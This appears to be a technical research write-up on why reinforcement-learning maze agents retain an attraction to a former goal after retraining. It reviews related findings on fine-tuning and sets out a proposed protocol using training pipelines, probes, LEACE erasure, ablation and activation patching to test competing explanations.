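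In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that accounts for rounding and found that 36% to 92% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning. Raising the learning rate largely removed the effect. They also found that rounding did not fully explain the result. Five training runs from the same starting model tended to change the same weights, even though they used different data and algorithms. For one type of weight matrix, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance.

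*Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the changes made by different reinforcement-learning runs are nearly perpendicular to each other. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two changes can affect the same weights and still be perpendicular, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) are. The paper also finds that most changes occur in the middle layers, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues found them spread fairly evenly across layers. Both findings are compatible with the drift near the output that Du and colleagues found, because changing an early or middle layer also affects the activations of every layer after it.

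For the same reason, a feature can change even if the weights that detect it stay the same, as in the three-weight network where training on red changed the response to blue.

### The pull back towards pretraining

Early training may also keep its influence because there was so much of it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, describe fine-tuned models as elastic, because further training can quickly return them to their pretrained behaviour. In their theory, a small amount of new training makes the model fit each earlier dataset worse, by an amount inversely proportional to the size of that dataset:

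|D_i| · ΔKL_i ≈ constant

Here |D_i| is the size of dataset i, and ΔKL_i is the increase in the distance between the model's outputs and that dataset. If the pretraining data were 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning data, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data would worsen about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes the model trained on all the datasets together, so the order of the stages doesn't affect the result.

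To test this, Ji and colleagues trained models to write positive film reviews, using between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, and then trained them on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training started with better scores but ended with worse ones, so their higher starting scores alone can't explain the larger drop. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the theory from whole datasets to individual training examples.

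The negative reviews directly opposed the earlier fine-tuning, so this experiment doesn't show that models revert without such opposing training. In a second test, models had a lower training loss when trained on an earlier copy's answers than on a later copy's. But the two cases used different texts, so the earlier answers may simply have been easier to predict. All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on models from 2024 or earlier.

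### What could carry over to a small agent

The link between closeness and retention is the most likely to apply to the maze agents, because Shenfeld and colleagues also found it in a small network. That network's initial training used only 500 pictures from each task, so the effect doesn't depend on extensive pretraining. However, the network had already trained on the digit task before fine-tuning, and every picture came with a number that identified the task. The maze agent's second goal can be new, and the agent isn't told which goal currently earns a reward.

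The large share of unchanged weights probably wouldn't carry over to a maze network. Brown and Young used a learning rate of 0.0001, about 33 times the typical value for language models. At that rate, a single Adam update could change a weight near 0.02 even in bfloat16. Zhu and colleagues also attribute the consistent location of the changes to structure created by pretraining, and contrast this with training from random weights. When they rotated parts of a pretrained network without changing its outputs, different runs no longer tended to change the same weights. A maze network has some structure by the start of its second stage, but three million steps on one goal may not produce structure comparable to that of a pretrained language model.

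In Ji and colleagues' theory, early training has an advantage only if it used more data. Brown and Young's two stages were equally long, so the theory predicts that the agents would retain both goals about equally. This fits Brown and Young's finding that, when the goals had nothing in common, a feature ended up with roughly the same score whichever stage it came from. But the theory doesn't take the order of training into account, so it can't explain why the second stage didn't overwrite the first.

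Most pretrained features stay useful in later stages, so their survival is good evidence for reuse. It provides little evidence about why an agent would keep a preference for blue, which is useless for reaching red crosses. The closest parallel to that preference is performance on the unrelated tests that Shenfeld and colleagues used to measure forgetting, which covered subjects such as common sense and general knowledge. Reinforcement learning left those scores almost unchanged, but even these tests depend on the general language ability that the model was still practising.

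## How to test the explanations in a small agent

A researcher can train dozens of copies of a maze agent, control everything each copy sees and edit any of its weights. Brown and Young published their code and data, so others can rebuild their agents. The protocol described here is a proposal with untested predictions, and the numbers of seeds, mazes and steps are suggestions.

### Training runs

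The protocol uses eight pipelines, each with two stages of 3 million steps and 30 random seeds.

| Pipeline | First goal | Second goal | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Blue diamond | Red cross | Produces the blue-seeking agent |
| Red cross only | Red cross | Red cross | Shows side effects of training on red crosses |
| Different colour | Black diamond | Red cross | Isolates the effect of blue |
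| Different shape | Blue ring | Red cross | Isolates the effect of the diamond |
| Shared colour | Red diamond | Red cross | Shows the effect of a feature that both goals have |
| Reversed | Red cross | Blue diamond | Shows the effect of order |
| Old goal present | Blue diamond | Red cross, with unrewarded blue diamonds | Adds corrective pressure |
| Other object present | Blue diamond | Red cross, with unrewarded black rings | Shows the effect of having any second object |

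The last pipeline is needed because any unrewarded object forces an agent to tell objects apart, which could change its response to blue. The reversed pipeline is new because Brown and Young never used blue for a second goal.

Some pipelines can share first-stage networks, so each seed needs five first stages and eight second stages. Training takes 1.17 billion steps in total, about 3.6 times as many as Brown and Young needed for their 108 agents without distractors.

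Reward recovers quickly after the goal changes, so most checkpoints should come early. The researcher could save the network at the switch, then 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 steps later, and so on up to 3 million. These checkpoints would show whether the attraction to blue drops and recovers, fades steadily or never changes.

At each checkpoint, the agent runs through test mazes that each contain a single object, such as a blue plus sign, a green diamond or a red cross. In a maze with two objects, an agent might stop choosing blue only because its attraction to red crosses has grown, so two-object tests can't replace the single-object ones.

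Tests with two objects should place both at the same distance from the agent, in steps and in a straight line. Mini and colleagues predicted from distances alone whether their mouse would reach the cheese, and were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the number of steps.

A more sensitive test is to give the agent two equally short routes to the red cross, with a blue plus sign on one of them. Even a weak attraction to the plus sign can show up here, because following it doesn't make the route longer. Arghal and colleagues ran a similar test on a language model, using a key that opened nothing, and the model took the key in 67.3% of runs. Such an attraction may not come from an earlier training stage, so agents trained only on red crosses should take the same test.

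### Sampling error and variation between seeds

If an agent reaches the blue object in a fraction p of n mazes, the standard error of that fraction is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 100 mazes, the standard error is largest when p is 0.5, at 5 percentage points. Brown and Young's scores for whole features have less sampling error because 123 of their 276 test pairs include a blue object.

Running more mazes does not reduce the differences between agents trained from different seeds. If those differences have a standard deviation of σ and there are m seeds, the standard error of a pipeline's average is

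√((σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / m)

Nobody has measured σ for these pipelines. If it were 15 percentage points and p were 0.5, the errors would be:

| Seeds | Mazes per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15.8 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 15.0 points |
| 30 | 100 | 2.9 points |
| 30 | 1,000 | 2.8 points |
| 60 | 100 | 2.0 points |

You would learn little about a typical agent from a single seed, even with 10,000 mazes, so training more agents helps far more than testing each one for longer.

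To estimate σ, the researcher subtracts the sampling variance from the observed variance and takes the square root. If the measured preferences of 30 agents had a standard deviation of 16 points, and the sampling standard deviation were 5 points, σ would be √(16² − 5²), or about 15.2 points.

The researcher should also plot every agent separately, since an average could hide a few with a strong attraction to blue. If one agent in ten has this attraction, training with 30 seeds gives a 96% chance of producing at least one.

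The main pipeline, the one with unrewarded blue diamonds and the one with black rings can all start from the same 30 blue-diamond networks. Comparing copies of the same network across these pipelines removes much of the variation that comes from the first stage.

### Where the network could store the preference

Brown and Young's list of layer sizes narrows down where to look. The final convolutional layer has 64 channels of 12 × 12 numbers, and each number depends on a patch of the picture 36 pixels wide, or just over two maze cells. A channel can therefore detect a blue diamond, but it can't compute how a distant agent should reach it. The 512-unit layer is the first that can combine the agent's location with the diamond's.

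The action head, which turns the 512 activations into four move probabilities, imposes a second limit. It calculates one score for each move, and only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. Four scores have three independent differences, so the activations can influence the agent's moves along only three directions. Both goals have to use those directions, even if they depend on entirely different units, so overlap there is inevitable and doesn't show that the goals share a representation.

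The channels of the final convolutional layer and the individual units of the 512-unit layer are better places to look. The researcher can also test the weights between these layers, where each channel has a block of 73,728 weights into the 512-unit layer. If a channel that detects blue diamonds and a channel that detects red crosses feed the same route-finding mechanism, training should have changed their blocks in similar ways. To check this, the researcher can subtract the random starting weights from the trained ones and calculate the cosine between the two changes, using channels that respond to walls as a baseline.

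### Probes for the old object's position

The probes need matched pictures that show the same maze and agent but have a blue diamond in different cells. The researcher fits linear probes to predict the diamond's row from each layer of the main agents, untrained networks and agents trained only on red crosses, and also from the raw pixels. Random guessing would be right about one time in eight.

The pixel probe will probably be almost perfect, because subtracting each pixel's red value from its blue value gives a positive number only where something is blue. As with the raw observations in Craftax, success on the activations alone would mean little. The researcher should therefore test whether the main agents preserve the diamond's position in the 512-unit layer better than the agents trained only on red crosses do. The researcher should also apply the probe from the end of the first stage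 to every later checkpoint without refitting it.

A probe can also succeed by memorising its training examples. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label words by part of speech using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every distinct word a random label and trained probes on those labels. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the part-of-speech labels minus accuracy on the random labels.

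| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could learn almost any labelling. Selectivity also changed which layer looked better. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

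In the maze, the real task labels each of the 64 cells by its row, and a control task could give each cell a random label from 1 to 8. Giving every cell its own label and shuffling the labels would not work, because that only renames the answers and leaves the task equally hard.

Selectivity can be low even when a layer fully encodes the diamond's position. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that a representation contains no information about the control task, because a probe in the paper scored 74.48% on random labels. A probe on the final convolutional layer could easily score well on random labels too. If the layer's channels map exactly where the diamond is, the probe can learn any rule that assigns labels to cells, including a random one.

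A probe that predicts whether the agent will head for the blue object needs a different control, because it might succeed only by detecting how close the object is. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in language models, where a step's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts the outcome. It shuffles outcomes among steps at the same position and checks that the probe does better on the unshuffled data. In the maze, the researcher would shuffle outcomes among pictures where the object is equally far away.

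### Removing the old object's position

*Amnesic probing* tests whether a network uses a feature by removing the directions that encode it and measuring how behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to grammatical information in the language model BERT. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but removing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words. Across the six properties studied, the probe's accuracy was not significantly correlated with how much removing the property affected word prediction.

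Their method for removing information fits a probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until no new probe works. This can delete hundreds of directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with this method and two alternatives. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words after they removed information about grammatical dependencies. Its accuracy before the removal was 94.12%.

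| Method | Projections | Information removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |

With repeated probes, removing random directions did more damage than removing the grammatical information, so the result was no evidence that BERT uses it. The other two methods gave a clear difference. Mean projection deletes the directions that separate the average activations of the groups. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every group has the same average activation, and derives the smallest edit that achieves this. For two groups, the edit reduces to

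x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The final convolutional layer has 9,216 activations, so estimating Σ would take a great many pictures. Mean projection doesn't need Σ, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying it first.

In the maze, the researcher should remove information about the old object's position, because removing only information about its presence could have no effect. Suppose a unit outputs 1 when a blue object is to the right, −1 when it is to the left and 0 when there is none. The unit's average is 0 with or without a blue object, so LEACE would not change the unit, even though it could steer the agent. Using one label for each of the 64 cells and another for "no blue object" avoids this problem and removes at most 64 directions.

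The choice of pictures also determines whether an edit aimed at one goal damages both. Suppose one unit detects blue diamonds and another detects red crosses. If every picture contains exactly one of these objects, the activations are (1, 0) for a diamond and (0, 1) for a cross. The difference between them is (1, −1), and deleting that direction turns both into (0.5, 0.5). The network can then no longer tell the objects apart, so the edit damages both goals even though their detectors are separate. If equal numbers of pictures show neither object, only a diamond, only a cross or both, the difference between the average activations with and without a diamond is (1, 0), and deleting that direction affects only the blue detector.

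A milder correlation can also make probes unreliable. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe may use features of the main task even when the target feature alone would give perfect accuracy, because the extra features help the probe separate the groups by a wider margin. In their experiments, the repeated-probe method removed more of the information the main task needed when the target and the main task were more strongly correlated.

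Even when LEACE succeeds, it only prevents linear classifiers from recovering the removed information. The 512-unit layer is nonlinear, so the researcher should also check that a small nonlinear probe fails to recover it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) distinguishes removing information across all the data from removing it within each category of the main task. For the maze agent, the categories could be the four possible first moves towards the red cross.

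### A fair comparison for each removal

Elazar and colleagues compared each removal with removing the same number of random directions. In the maze network, that comparison is too easy to pass because removing a random direction would hardly affect the agent. On average, only 0.6% of a random direction's squared length in the 512-unit layer lies within the three directions that influence the moves. A harder comparison is to remove the encoded position of an object that the agent ignores, or random directions that account for as much of the variation in the activations as the directions being tested. When the researcher removes whole channels, the comparison channels should be about as active as the ones being tested.

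Elazar and colleagues also gave BERT the correct labels after the removal and retrained its later layers to see whether its performance recovered. In the maze, retraining could teach the agent a new preference, so the researcher can instead add back the average activation for a blue object in the relevant cell. If the attraction returns, it depended on the object's position and not on something else that the edit destroyed.

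A difference in strength between the two preferences can also bias the result. Suppose an agent reaches red crosses in 98% of mazes and blue plus signs in 60%. The same damage might sharply reduce the second figure and hardly affect the first, which would look like a separate pathway for blue. The researcher should therefore also remove the red cross's position and check that this harms only the pursuit of red crosses. Repeating both removals in the reversed pipeline, where blue diamonds are the more recent goal, would be a further check.

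### Replacement values and backup units

Ablation also requires choosing a replacement for the original activation. Zero is the simplest option, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not necessarily neutral for a network, and repeats its main tests with average activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeros can push a model's activations well outside their usual range. It favors averages or activations from another input, which remove only the information that varies between inputs.

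Setting activations to their average can do much more damage than setting them to zero, as *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. The maze network may behave the same way. If a channel is active only where there is a blue object, zero means there is no blue object, while the average resembles a faint blue object in every cell.

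*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces activations with a constant chosen to preserve the model's performance. In the maze, we would have to choose which goal's performance to preserve, which would bias the comparison between the goals. The best replacement is probably the activation from the same maze without the blue object, because the network can actually produce that state. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also describes activations from other inputs as probably the most principled choice. A result would be more convincing if it also held when zeros and averages were used as replacements.

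*The Hydra Effect* also reports self-repair in language models, where other components can make up for a deleted one. In a maze network, simple redundancy could mask the effect of an ablation. Suppose two channels each send a signal of 1 when they detect blue, and the agent approaches whenever the total is at least 1. Deleting either channel alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though deleting both removes the attraction.

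The researcher should therefore delete channels in growing groups, starting with those that respond most to blue. This may still miss some channels, as happened with those that track the mouse's cheese.

### Patching activations

Activation patching can show that a group of channels is enough to produce the attraction, even when backups hide its removal. The researcher runs the agent on two pictures that differ only in whether a plus sign is blue or black, then copies selected channels from the blue run into the black one. If s is the score of the move towards the object minus the average score of the other moves, the fraction of the effect that the patch restores is

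(s_patched − s_black) / (s_blue − s_black)

If s is 3.0 with the blue object, 0.5 with the black one and 2.5 after patching, the patched channels restore 80% of the difference. Copying every channel would restore all of it without showing which channels matter, so the aim is to find the smallest group that restores most of it.

The researcher can also patch activations between checkpoints. Each unit keeps its place in the network throughout training, so the researcher can give both checkpoints the same picture and replace the finished agent's activations with those from the end of the first stage. If the finished agent still heads for the blue object, its later layers can still use the old encoding. If it heads there only with its own activations, the encoding and the later layers have changed together.

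### Resetting and retraining

Replacing the action head would test whether the two goals control movement through the same units. The researcher freezes the rest of the trained network, gives the head new weights close to zero, and trains only those weights on mazes with red crosses. If blue objects and red crosses activate the same units in the 512-unit layer, the new head will send the agent to blue objects too, even though its training included none. If blue objects activate different units, the head will not have learned to connect those units to movement, and the attraction should disappear.

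A test of reduced plasticity has to take place when the goal changes. The researcher trains a network with random weights to reproduce the blue-diamond agent's behaviour, as in Iterated Relearning, then trains it on red crosses. The copying stage must include blue objects, and the new network's preferences should match the original's before it trains on red crosses. Copying can change how a network generalises, so a second group of networks should start from the original agent's weights and go through the same copying stage.

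If reduced plasticity explains the result, the fresh networks should learn a stronger attraction to crosses than this second group and keep less of their attraction to blue. If the two groups end up alike, reduced plasticity is not the cause.

Brown and Young suggest that far longer training might make earlier values less important, citing work in which networks generalised better after extended training. Running the second stage for 30 million steps, ten times the original length, would test this. If the old preference stays level, that would fit the explanation that training puts no pressure on the agent to correct it. A slow decline could come from interference or from features of the new goal gradually replacing the old ones.

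Adding weight decay only in the second stage gives a clearer result. A coefficient of 0.1 is strong enough to make the attraction to blue fade, unless that attraction depends on weights that the new task keeps reinforcing. The researcher also needs to apply the same decay to agents trained only on red crosses, to check that it doesn't simply prevent learning.

### What each explanation and arrangement predicts

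This table gives the expected attraction to blue at the end of the second stage.

| Change to training | No corrective pressure | Reuse | Reduced plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add unrewarded blue diamonds | Falls close to the level of agents trained only on red crosses | Falls only partly, or falls at a cost to learning red crosses | Falls slowly and only partly |
| Add weight decay | Fades | Persists | May fade as the attraction to crosses grows |
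| Copy the agent into a fresh network at the switch | Little change | Little change | Becomes weaker, while crosses become more attractive |
| Make the second stage ten times as long | Stays level or drifts slowly | Stays level or grows | Slowly gives way to crosses, or stays level if learning has stalled |

The next table covers edits to the finished agent. Its last column describes a network in which separate detectors for each object feed one route-finding mechanism.

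| Test | Shared representation | Separate pathway | Separate detectors, shared route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the blue object's position from the final convolutional layer | Harms both goals | Harms only the old preference | Harms only the old preference |
| Remove the units in the 512-unit layer that matter most for reaching red crosses | Harms both goals | Harms only the new goal | Harms both goals |
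| Retrain only the action head on red crosses | Attraction to blue returns | Attraction to blue disappears | Attraction to blue returns |
| Compare the weights leading out of the two detectors | No separate detectors to compare | Little similarity | Strong similarity |

No single row is enough to tell the explanations apart. For example, removing the blue object's position can't show whether the agent has a fully separate pathway or separate detectors with a shared route.

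### Results that would remain ambiguous

If removing a feature harms performance on both goals, the cause could be a shared representation or general damage to navigation. If the agent also bumps into walls more often or fails to reach objects of any kind, that suggests general damage. But damage to a shared part of the route-finding mechanism would look much the same, because the agent needs that mechanism to reach every object.

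If removing a feature has no effect, the agent may not use it, a backup may have replaced it, or the network may encode it in a form the edit missed. Patching can reveal a backup, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

If the attraction to blue fades when unrewarded blue diamonds are present, corrective pressure is enough to remove it. This doesn't prove that the attraction survived in the main pipeline only because such pressure was missing, since the agent could have been reusing a blue detector that it could also do without. The weight-decay runs would help, but decay also keeps weights small, which can make a network easier to retrain. A loss of blue together with a stronger attraction to crosses would fit both a lack of corrective pressure and reduced plasticity, and only the runs with fresh networks could distinguish them.

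The blue and diamond features may persist for different reasons. The filters that detect diamonds could survive because the network reuses them, while the link from blue to movement could survive because nothing corrects it. Averaging results over the two features would hide this difference. Averaging over seeds would also hide differences between networks if some share a representation and others build separate pathways.
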